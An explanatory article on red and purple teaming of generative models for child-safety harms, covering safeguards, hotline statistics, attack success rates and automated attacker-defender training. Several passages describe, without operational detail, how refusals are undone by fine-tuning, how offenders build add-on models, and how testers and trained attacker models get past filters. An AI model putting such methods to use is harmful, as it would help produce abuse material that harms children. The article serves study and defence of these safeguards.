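# Red teaming and purple teaming of generative models before release, for child safety and sexual-image misuse

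## Generative models, their safeguards and the harms in question

Red teaming is structured testing in which testers act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. Companies that build generative models, meaning AI models that produce text, images, audio or video on request, use it before release to find out what harm a model could do if misused. A safeguard here is anything that stops harmful output. In purple teaming, the attackers work with the blue team, the people who build, run and repair the safeguards. Both sides share findings as they go, and the attackers test each repair.

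The harms that developers test for include child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whether photographed or made by AI; non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning real or synthetic intimate images of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent; and text used for grooming or extortion. Testing for these harms is difficult, partly because making CSAM is a crime in many countries even when a tester does it, and partly because the result depends heavily on which parts of the system the tester attacked.

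### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a swimming club asks a commercial image generator for a picture of a child at a lesson to use in its leaflet. The request is harmless, but it combines a child with swimwear, so it is more similar than most requests to those the service has to block.

The request first goes through a filter, usually a classifier, which is a smaller model that scores how likely the text is to break the rules. The service refuses the request if the score is above a set threshold. If the developer sets the threshold too low, the swimming club gets a false refusal (a harmless request that a safeguard blocks), and if it is too high, harmful requests go through.

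If the user also uploads a photograph for the model to edit, the service can compare it with a list of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images that analysts have already confirmed as CSAM. Much of that list comes from hotlines, the bodies authorised to receive and process reports of CSAM. The American hotline, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Hash matching works only on known images, so it cannot detect CSAM that a model has just generated.

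The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, explains in *Harm without limits* (2026) that text-to-image models break a request into small pieces and match them to visual concepts learned from billions of labelled images. Developers can build protection into the model in two ways. Before training, they can leave out websites known to host CSAM and check the rest of the data with hashes and classifiers. Some also remove adult pornography, because a model may be able to combine things that appeared only separately in its training data, an ability called concept fusion. After training, they can train the model further to decline certain requests. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, survey these measures and note that it is an open question whether removing, say, 99.9% of the CSAM from a dataset is enough to stop a model from learning to produce it.

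An output filter checks the generated image before the user receives it. Because this classifier examines the image itself, it can catch a bad result from an innocent-sounding request. The last safeguard is account monitoring, which tracks a user's behaviour over time. It can help distinguish someone who submits forty variations of a refused request from a legitimate user, such as a swimming club, even if each attempt is mild on its own. The company can close the account, and in the United States it must report suspected CSAM to NCMEC once it becomes aware of it. Kale and colleagues note that some providers also direct such users to help services.

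A tester who attacks the finished product tests all of its safeguards at once. If nothing harmful comes out, the developer learns that the safeguards worked in combination, but not which of them blocked the harmful output. That becomes important as soon as some of the safeguards are no longer in place.

### Publishing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through its own servers. In an open release, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. Some releases fall in between, such as those that give the weights to a select group.

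An open release removes the request filter, the output filter and the account monitoring, because none of them is part of the model file. Some developers ship a filter with the weights, but it runs on a computer they don't control. Kale and colleagues state that content moderation is not feasible for open deployments, that the filters are vulnerable, and that users can easily reverse trained refusal by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small dataset of their own.

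Data filtering lasts longest because a user can't simply switch on something the model never learned, though fine-tuning can still teach it. The IWF describes a cheap form of fine-tuning that produces small add-on files. These run offline on ordinary home computers, where developers can't recall or patch them. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such models, some of them built to reproduce the likeness of identified abuse victims.

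Developers therefore learn little about an open release by testing the finished product with its filters. Testing the model without those filters is more relevant, ideally after the kind of fine-tuning an offender would attempt. Researchers have proposed models that degrade when someone fine-tunes them for a harmful task, but Kale and colleagues note that building this resistance often requires training on that task, and developers generally cannot train on CSAM.

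### What "before deployment" means

"Before release" can refer to more than one date. Thorn, an American nonprofit that works on child safety technology, drew up the guidelines *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) with the group All Tech Is Human and several AI companies. The guidelines define deploying a model as either putting it into a production environment or making it available for use. These can happen on quite different dates, and each can happen many times.

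A developer may give a model first to its own staff, then to a few hundred invited users, then to paying customers and finally to everyone. Some months later it may replace the model with a new version under the same name. A new feature can matter as much as a new model. For example, once an image generator that took only text starts to accept photographs, users can ask it to alter a picture of a real person, which the earlier tests did not cover.

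Other companies then build the model into their own products. They may add or loosen filters, or fine-tune the model for a new purpose. Thorn distinguishes first-party providers, which host only models built in their own organisation, from third-party providers, which host other people's. Red teaming is less common on third-party platforms, according to Kale and colleagues, so the product may reach the public without having been red teamed in that form.

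The most workable reading of "before deployment" is before a particular version, with particular safeguards, reaches a particular group of users. Each update or widening of access then counts as a new deployment, and earlier test results apply only as far as the model, safeguards and users have stayed the same. Open release is the exception, because the developer can no longer hold everything back once the model is published. This reading fits Thorn's guidelines, which call for child-safety work while developers build, deploy and maintain a model, and the IWF's position that independent auditing should take place before and after launch.

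### The harms

Thorn defines CSAM as an image or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor, and includes lewd content in which the child engages in no sexual activity. Its definition of AI-generated CSAM covers both wholly generated images and existing images with generated elements added. Some of these images show a child who does not exist. Others start from an ordinary photograph of a real child, or from a record of real abuse that an offender alters and extends, which makes the child in it a victim again. Even wholly fictional images do harm, because they add to the material that investigators must search to find children in danger. IWF analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the event shown never happened.

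"Nudifying" software takes a photograph of a clothed person and produces a nude version. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that newer services can also make sexual videos of anyone with a publicly available photograph. The result is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) if the person is an adult who has not agreed to it, and can be CSAM if the person is a child. A classifier can estimate nudity and apparent age from an image, but it cannot detect whether the person consented, which makes NCII difficult to filter for.

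The main concerns with generated text are grooming and sexual extortion. Thorn defines grooming as establishing a trusted relationship with a child to prepare them for abuse and make them less likely to seek help. Sexual extortion is a threat to distribute private and sensitive material of a child unless the child complies with a demand, which may be for more images, sexual favours or money. A language model could write the messages for either. Some cases involve both image and text harms. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which children refused to send a nude image, and the offender then made one with AI and used it to blackmail them.

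In all of these cases the user wants the harmful output and is typically an adult. Harm to a child who is using the product is a separate problem. In 2025 the IWF found companion sites offering explicit conversations with simulated child characters, which is misuse, and no real child need take part in the chat. By contrast, a companion chatbot can turn sexual in a conversation with a real thirteen-year-old without anyone attacking it. Testers look for misuse by playing a determined offender. They look for harm to child users by playing an ordinary child, perhaps one who has lied about her age, and may find it without trying to trick the model.

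Age alone doesn't determine which problem a case belongs to. NCMEC notes that a child's classmates often create the fake images that circulate in schools. These cases are still misuse even though the user and the victim are both children, because the user wants the harmful image.

### What the hotlines count

The IWF's best-known figures are counts of webpages. According to the notes to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), each "report" is one page or URL, which may contain one or more images. The IWF (2025) recorded 199 reports of AI-generated CSAM from January to October 2024 and 426 in the same months of 2025. Between those two periods, the number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. A headline about material "more than doubling" is therefore accurate only for webpages.

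The IWF's full-year figures are 193 reports in 2024 and 491 in 2025. The figure of 193 can't belong to the same series as the ten-month figure of 199. The full-year series covers only realistic imagery, which probably explains the discrepancy. The 491 reports yielded 8,029 criminal images and videos, of which 3,443 were videos, up from 13 videos in 2024.

The growth has continued into 2026. In October, the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives 6,310 still images for those six months and 4,512 for all of 2025, so the monthly average nearly tripled. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 for 2025, which barely affects the comparison.

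It is harder to say how much of this increase is growth in the material itself, because the IWF says its video total depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. The material is also still a small part of the hotline's work. The IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* gives a total of 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, so the 491 come to about one in 630.

NCMEC's figures are much larger and need more care. It received 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC breaks down the last figure like this:

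| What the 2025 report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM detected in training data by Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, from other companies | over 12,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
| Users attempting to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and text prompts | over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
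| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | over 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |

Roughly three quarters of the total came from companies scanning data before or during training. The rows add up to about 1.43 million, and the rest is presumably rounding. Those scans are a safeguard, and they look for existing material in the data. NCMEC also counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI CSAM, which matches the sum of the three user rows before "other uses". Most of the reports in those rows are of people putting an existing abuse file into an AI tool. The row that most plainly describes AI-generated CSAM in users' hands has 7,000 reports, and it combines possession with generation.

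Amazon's share surprised NCMEC. Amazon and its subsidiaries made 64,195 reports of every kind in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's investigation. Not all such reports turn out to contain CSAM. Amazon told reporters that its scanning is "deliberately cautious" and that it knows of no case of its models generating CSAM, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC says the 1.1 million reports contained no information it could act on.

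For months many people read these numbers as a count of AI-made images. An article from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society attributes much of this misreading to NCMEC's reporting form, where one checkbox covered material found in training data, new AI-generated images and text-only requests. Nearly 80% of the "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated CSAM, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. The misreading also appears in research. Kale and colleagues cite 440,000 reports "of AI-generated material" for that half-year and compare them with 7,000 for 2023 and 2024, although NCMEC's own totals for those two years add up to nearly 72,000.

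Although the number of reports greatly overstates how much AI-made material companies found, the companies' own labels greatly understate it. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 of the files they sent to NCMEC as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff put more than 158,000 in that category. The 158,000 files are probably the best single figure, though they cover three years and only what reached NCMEC. More than 275 victims had been identified by the end of 2025.

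Children's own accounts measure the harm more directly. Report Remove, a British service, lets under-18s ask for the removal of sexual images of themselves. According to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026), it received 397 reports with images that the child believed to be faked in all of 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, although "faked" includes ordinary photo editing. Surveys reach children who never contact a hotline. In one cited by Kale and colleagues, 1 in 17 American teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. In another they cite, 13% of American victims of sexual extortion said the perpetrator had used AI to make the blackmail material. None of these figures include adults whose photographs have been nudified, because both hotlines count the abuse of children.

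## Red teaming: testing by attack

Red teamers look for possible harms in advance, while the hotlines' figures describe harm that has already happened. The term "red teaming" covers exercises that differ widely in effort. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises from public reports and found that some gave each tester 30 to 50 minutes per task, while others ran for six or seven months. A company that says it has "red teamed" a model has therefore disclosed very little unless it also describes what the testers did.

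### Where the term comes from

People practiced red teaming before it had that name. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that its precursors include the Roman Catholic Church's devil's advocates, who argued against proposed saints, and wargames in which officers try out a battle plan. By the 1960s, according to Feffer and colleagues, the American military was using "red team" for the people who played the Soviet Union against a blue team that represented the United States.

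Computer security adopted the idea and began working with some of the hackers it had tried to keep out. Governments and the press treated hackers as criminals in the 1980s, but in 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify about weak security. By the early 2010s, Google and Facebook were paying outsiders who reported flaws.

AI developers use the term "red teaming" more narrowly than military and security professionals do. Military and security red teams study people and procedures as well as machines, whereas most red teaming of generative models consists of entering prompts and adjusting them based on the replies. Some security professionals object. One told Singh and colleagues, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models," and saw the job as telling a company that it needed a risk assessment. Governments adopted the term anyway. An American executive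 order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to disclose their adversarial testing.

### Red teaming and its neighbours

Feffer and colleagues offer questions for anyone planning or reading about a red-teaming exercise. Five of them are the most useful for distinguishing red teaming from similar activities: what the testers are testing, which threat they are testing it against, who they are, what access they have, and what counts as success.

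A benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that evaluators give to every model in the same form so that they can compare the scores. Red teamers adapt each attempt to the model's last reply. This lets them find failures that nobody thought to put on a list, but it also makes their results hard to compare. Researchers often combine the two methods by starting from a standard list of harmful requests and having a program rewrite each one until the model complies. This counts as red teaming, even though the list is a benchmark, because the program reacts to a particular model.

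In a penetration test, security specialists break into a system to find and measure its technical weaknesses. A red team in the older sense also examines the organisation around the system, including whether a moderator who receives an alert at 3 a.m. knows what to do with it. By that standard, much AI "red teaming" is closer to a penetration test, because attacking a model with prompts doesn't show a developer how its moderators would respond.

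An audit checks a system or company against a standard. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from the security literature that treating a red team as an audit makes people share less about possible weaknesses, presumably because staff expect to be judged.

People who jailbreak chatbots for fun, coaxing them past their rules, may use the same techniques as professional testers. But they lack the structure of a stated threat, a record of failed attempts, and someone with a duty to act on the results. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, added that structure when it paid outside hackers for each vulnerability they found in its AI features, according to Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024). Snap first gave them about a hundred descriptions of prohibited images to try to produce. One member of its safety team was surprised that many of the hackers got past the filters despite knowing little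 about AI.

The hardest case is the tester who behaves like an ordinary user. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, counts testing with harmless prompts as red teaming if the aim is to see whether they produce harmful output. Such testing fits the definition used here as long as the tester is deliberately looking for a failure, but the method is less developed. A practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

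### The steps of an exercise

Ofcom gives the example of a social media platform that is about to install a chatbot that produces images and sound. Children are likely to use it, and the platform wants to know whether the chatbot will generate pornography.

The platform first needs a threat model, a description of who might cause the failure, what they want and what resources they have. It could look at past incidents with similar chatbots and ask civil society groups how children come across such material. If the threat model is vague, testers have to choose which risks to test, and they may choose the easiest. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues studied, testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because it was easy to get harmful output there.

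The choice of testers also affects what they find. Developers can pick specialists, hire a crowd or use other AI models. A specialist in child protection knows how offenders approach children, but may not think of what a fourteen-year-old would type. The languages used in testing matter too. According to Ofcom, the safety company ActiveFence had experts in child safety, self-harm, hate speech and other fields write more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages.

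Testers can attack a model through the finished product or a programming interface, or they can work with a version without safeguards or with the weights. The right choice depends on whether the release is closed or open. Feffer and colleagues also ask whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. Few testers can spend every evening for months on one goal, as an offender can.

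Testers need to record failed attacks as carefully as successful ones, along with the model version and settings. Otherwise nobody can calculate the attack success rate, and the blue team may be unable to reproduce the problem.

Someone then has to grade the outputs. The simplest scheme has two grades, safe and unsafe. ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates refusals from replies in which the model misunderstood the request or produced nonsense. All of these replies are harmless today, but a model that misunderstood the request hasn't identified it as harmful, and a more capable successor might understand it and comply.

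Severity is a separate judgement that combines how bad an output is with how likely users are to obtain it. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a failure that takes a long conversation to produce (more than 20 exchanges, for example), because ordinary users don't behave that way. This is reasonable for accidental harm but a poor rule for CSAM or grooming, where the concern is persistent users.

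Finally, the team reports to someone who can act on the findings. Feffer and colleagues want the report to include the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did in response and what other evaluations it ran. The developer might retrain the model, add a filter or restrict the release, and the team might then attack the repaired system again. Ofcom advises firms to keep the option of cancelling the launch.

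### Human and automated attackers

Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for manual and automated testing. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Showing two replies doubled the chances of finding a failure, and the workers' choices provided training data for a model that scored harm. At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The company collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with four levels of protection.

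According to the automated harm model's scores, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. The workers' own ratings, however, showed no clear trend with size for any type.

The study also showed weaknesses in using a crowd. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks. Workers were paid by the task, and some reused a template to complete more tasks. Ganguli and colleagues had informally found successful kinds of attack that never appeared in the crowd's data. Reviewers who re-rated a sample of conversations often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

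*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, replaced the crowd with software. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. Of half a million questions written with no particular target, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. The researchers then trained the attacking model by rewarding it for each offensive reply, and one version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time.

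The gain came with a loss of variety. The attacker kept exploiting one weakness, and 78% of that version's questions contained the same word. Questions written by people were also more openly offensive. Of those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset, 36% were offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of the untargeted machine-written ones. A program can therefore find innocent-looking questions that trigger bad replies and that a person trying to be provocative may overlook.

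Automated grading has since become normal in research. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 39 graded attacks with a classifier, 35 with a language model and only 13 with human annotators; some used more than one method. Government institutes have made such tests easier to run. In 2024, for example, the UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, a platform with prompt databases and ready-made code.

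Working testers seem less convinced by automated tools. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed people in China who red team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Of 15 testers, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One safety researcher's day consisted of reading about new threats, designing tests with colleagues, simulating attacks, and writing up the results with suggested improvements. When testers did use AI, they often used it to expand on human work. One had a chatbot rewrite a scarce example of convincing misinformation into many variants, and his whole team adopted the method. Most of the 15 worked on text models and eight on image models, but only two had tested video, the format in which the IWF has seen rapid growth.

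### Attack success rate

The usual summary of an exercise is a single fraction:

**Attack success rate = attempts judged successful ÷ all attempts**

If 40 out of 1,000 attempts produce forbidden output, the rate is 4%. This rate depends on the attempts as well as the model. In the experiment at DeepMind, the same chatbot produced rates of 3.7% and over 40% when only the questions changed. A tester can lower the rate by adding a thousand weak attempts, or raise it by repeating one that works.

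The reported success rate also depends on how many tries testers allow. Suppose a harmful request succeeds 1% of the time. If testers count every attempt separately, they will report about 1%. If they make 100 independent tries per request and count the request as a success when any of them works, they will report about 63%. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to what an offender who can keep retrying would experience.

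In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain when two success rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another. The rates must estimate comparable things, so the kinds of attack, the conditions and the definition of success have to match. The grading must also measure what it is supposed to measure. They liken a mismatch, which a larger sample cannot fix, to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

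Grading turns out to be a serious problem. Wan and colleagues took 1,040 responses from two language models under the same attack and ran eight common automated graders over them. The resulting success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One grader rated the first model as the more vulnerable and another rated the second as the more vulnerable, while a human annotator found little difference between them. (Only the second grader's gap survived a correction for multiple comparisons.)

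The graders disagreed partly because they defined harm differently. Some counted any reply without a refusal, while others counted only output that matched the request. Some of the disagreement came from plain errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. The cutoff also mattered. With one grader's five-point scores, counting everything from 3 up gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The human labels came from one person and the requests from one English-language list, so the exact figures won't carry over to sexual imagery. But a developer that reports a success rate without describing its grader omits something that could change the result severalfold.

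### What a clean result proves

Now suppose that testers make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. The attack success rate is zero, but the true failure rate may not be.

Call the true rate *p*. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

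(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. For 3,000 attempts, it is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of that length would occur less than one time in twenty.

If a popular service received ten million similar requests, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures. The test can't rule out that many, though there may be none. To bring the bound down to ten failures in ten million requests, the testers would need three million clean attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same gap between a small beta test and billions of requests. Their partial remedy is to estimate each test query's probability of producing the bad behaviour and extrapolate from the highest probabilities. This let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times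 the volume they had tested.

The bound also holds only if the grader catches every failure. One grader that Wan and colleagues tried missed 21 of the 48 successful attacks that the human annotator had marked, so it caught only 56%. At that rate, the bound for 3,000 attempts would rise from 0.1% to about 0.18%, or nearly 18,000 failures in ten million requests.

Testers often try the same task many times, and they cannot simply count each attempt as an independent trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives examples of repeated attempts from developers' own reports. Anthropic counted challenge tasks with up to 30 attempts at each, and a Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. In the worst case, where every attempt at a task must end the same way, 100 tasks with 30 attempts each amount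 to 100 trials, and the bound is 3%.

An adversary who adapts undermines the calculation more than any of this. The formula treats future requests as random draws from the same pool as the test requests, but an offender changes his approach after each refusal, keeps whatever gets him closer to the output he wants, and may share the result with others.

If exactly one phrasing in 10,000 defeats a model's safeguards, and does so every time, testers who try 3,000 phrasings at random have about a 74% chance of missing it. They will then correctly report an upper bound of 0.1% on the success rate of random phrasings. That bound doesn't apply once an offender finds the phrasing and posts it on a forum, because everyone who copies it will succeed every time. The developer needs to know whether a working attack exists and how much effort it would take to find. Account monitoring can limit how many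 attempts an offender gets, but only on a closed service.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, suggests putting effort into a few skilled and persistent attackers rather than a longer list of prompts. If an attack campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign reduces the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A fixed benchmark aimed at a harm with a rate of one in a thousand would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful output to provide as much evidence. A campaign that breaks 90% of safe and unsafe models alike would provide no evidence about whether a model is safe, despite its high success rate. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign. Kaur also leaves open how adaptive attacks behave on very rare harms.

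### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming comes close to security theater when companies and officials present it "as a panacea for every possible risk". Security theater makes people feel safer without making them much safer. The term "red teaming" has no agreed meaning, so a company can satisfy a demand for it with almost any exercise. There is no standard for reporting, and only three of the six exercises they studied led to published examples of specific harmful outputs. It was often unclear what developers did about the findings. Such a process can become a formality, since all six exercises found problematic behaviour and none ended in a decision to withhold the model.

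They also criticise researchers' choice of targets. Of 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data. CSAM plainly belongs in the second group, which had received less attention.

Feffer and colleagues also report that in all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They call such tests necessary but perhaps insufficient, and acknowledge that companies may do more in private than they disclose. The tests are not always a rubber stamp, since Ofcom reports that OpenAI restricted the release of a voice-copying system after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. However, experts also told Ofcom that some firms skip the repairs because they are eager to launch.

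Kaur accepts the critics' premises but rejects the conclusion some people draw from them, that safety tests are close to worthless. A test can give good evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones, and testers can calculate the dividing line in advance. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at the usual 95% confidence level, 299 independent trials without a failure are enough, and many existing benchmarks are larger than that. For very rare harms, no practical number of prompts is enough. In Kaur's view, testing becomes theatre when a company cites a test that can only detect common failures as if it settled whether rare ones occur.

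Researchers disagree about the remedy. Feffer and colleagues want public guidelines, whereas Singh and colleagues point out that military red teams deliberately work outside standard procedures, and that a checklist would make them less effective. The two positions could be reconciled if a regulator standardised what developers must report about an exercise but let testers devise their own attacks. For the public, that would answer much of the charge, but it would do less to address pressure inside the company.

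### How organisations weaken the findings

Ren and colleagues studied that pressure by interviewing 17 people from technology companies, universities, outside testing firms and government projects. Two of the 17 took part in pilot interviews.

Starting late caused much of the trouble. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw means expensive rework and a late launch. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss was already hinting that the red team should let the defending blue team win. On a weather-forecasting system, another tester's team found that it could pause the sensors that fed the AI. The defenders could not fix this because the flaw was in the basic design. Managers ordered the attacks to stop, and the tester said they wanted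 the blue team to win.

An instruction like that also makes the statistics unreliable. If testers try less hard, the attack success rate falls even though the model hasn't changed, and nobody reading the figure later could tell why it fell.

In other cases, red teaming covered only what the rules required. One outside expert received a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether a chatbot would repeat any of them. An engineer at an online retailer said the firm aimed to be the second-least compliant company in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. Ren and colleagues call this "mediocracy". Checking only for listed terms can miss sexual harms, because a model can write an entire grooming conversation without using any of them.

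Testers who worked alongside the developers knew how the developers had trained the model, so they tended to attack it in the ways the developers expected. One manager told testers not to bother with any strategy already described online, assuming the engineers had guarded against it, although a red team is supposed to check such assumptions.

Red teams were also small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team, and in another case the red team was four part-time interns. Most of the companies gave no formal psychological support to the people who had to look at harmful output.

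This is only the testers' account, from a small group recruited in one country through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half of them had been red teaming for less than a year. It can't establish how common such pressure is, or whether it is as strong at the American companies that build many of the best-known models. But the incentives it describes are hardly unique to China. Feffer and colleagues had already suggested that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because it has conflicting interests, while outsiders who would recommend it usually lack the power to block one. Ren and colleagues propose involving testers throughout development, when a design flaw is still easy to fix, and researching the users whom the tests should protect. When they asked testers who those users were, the answers ranged from teenagers to "only consumers" of the company's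 own shopping platform.

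## Blue and purple teaming, and how they differ from red teaming

Red teaming finds failures, but making a model safer also requires repairing the safeguard that let the harmful output through and checking the repair. Blue teaming is the defensive work, and purple teaming combines attack and defence. AI researchers adopted both terms from computer security, though some of what they call purple teaming involves almost no people.

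### Blue and purple teams in computer security

*Blue team*, a glossary page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two official definitions of the term. In the first, a blue team defends an organisation's systems against mock attackers over a long period, under rules that a neutral group enforces. In the second, it is a group of independent reviewers who examine a customer's network and recommend fixes, often before a red team starts work.

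At an AI company, the blue team is usually made up of defenders, including the engineers who train a model to refuse and set the filters' thresholds, and the moderators who review flagged accounts. Most of this work goes on whether or not anyone is running a test. For example, if a swimming club complains that the service refused to make a picture for its leaflet, the blue team has to work out whether it can safely loosen the filter.

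The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets detailed rules for how red and purple teaming fit together in simulated attacks on the live systems of large banks and other financial firms. Testers attack for at least twelve weeks without the blue team knowing about the test. The Commission reasons that security staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. The two sides work together only afterwards, when they replay the attack and hold a purple-teaming exercise, in which they may discuss other attacks or try ones that the testers couldn't finish.

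The European Central Bank (ECB), in its *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), requires this exercise within ten weeks of the end of the secret phase. It allows purple teaming during the secret phase only as a last resort, for example when the blue team has caught the testers and the test would otherwise have to stop. In one such arrangement, "catch-and-release", the defenders report each detection to the testers and let them continue once they confirm that the activity was theirs. The ECB does not intend purple teaming to replace the secret phase, and warns that a blue team may find it hard to switch from defending to cooperating.

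Secrecy matters less when the target is a model, because a filter gives a request the same score whether or not anyone has announced a test. But a company that wants to know how its moderators would handle an alert on a holiday weekend can't warn them first.

### How the terms reached AI

*Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (2021) was an early proposal in which a purple team would work with the red and blue teams to keep models robust against attack, an orange team would educate the developers, and a green team would build secure models from the start. *Can LLMs be Fooled?* (2024) later grouped red, blue, green and purple teams for language models under the name "chroma teaming". Neither set of terms has become standard.

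Meta brought the term "purple teaming" more publicity in 2023 with its Purple Llama project, which published cybersecurity tests for language models and Llama Guard, a model that filters requests and replies. The project supplies tools for both attack and defence, but downloading them does not by itself amount to purple teaming.

"Violet teaming", which the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya proposed in the same year, is a different idea. A violet team looks for ways an AI system could damage an institution or a public good, then uses the same system to build a defence. For example, if testers found that a language model could write convincing grooming messages, a violet team might use that model to help a children's platform detect such messages. The platform would be safer, but the model itself might be just as easy to misuse.

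### Training the attacker and the defender together

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used "purple teaming" or similar ideas for automated training. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training*, made an attacker and a defender from the same language model. In each round the two conversed, and a separate judge model labelled the defender's replies safe or unsafe, with an explanation. The researchers then trained the attacker to draw out more unsafe replies and the defender to recognise them. The topics included insults, discrimination and mental health.

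By the end of training, the strongest attacker drew unsafe replies from the defender 11.9% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the original model. An older attacker, from before training began, succeeded against the same defender only 0.99% of the time, so testing with that attacker alone would have made the defender look about twelve times safer. On an English test set not used for training, the rate of unsafe replies fell less, from about 8.7% to 5%.

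Some later systems have a single model play both sides. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the model writes an attack and then answers it as the defender. When the researchers trained only an attacker, its attacks converged on a few themes, but attacks from the model that played both roles stayed varied. An external judge scores both the attack and the answer in this method, according to *MAGIC* (2026). *TriPlay-RL* (2026) also trains the judge, as a third role alongside the attacker and the defender.

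In the largest published example, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker against a population of defenders, using about as much computing power as the company uses for this stage of training its main models. The attacker earned a reward for each valid failure it caused, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their assigned task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Adding defenders with different weaknesses gave it an incentive to study each one.

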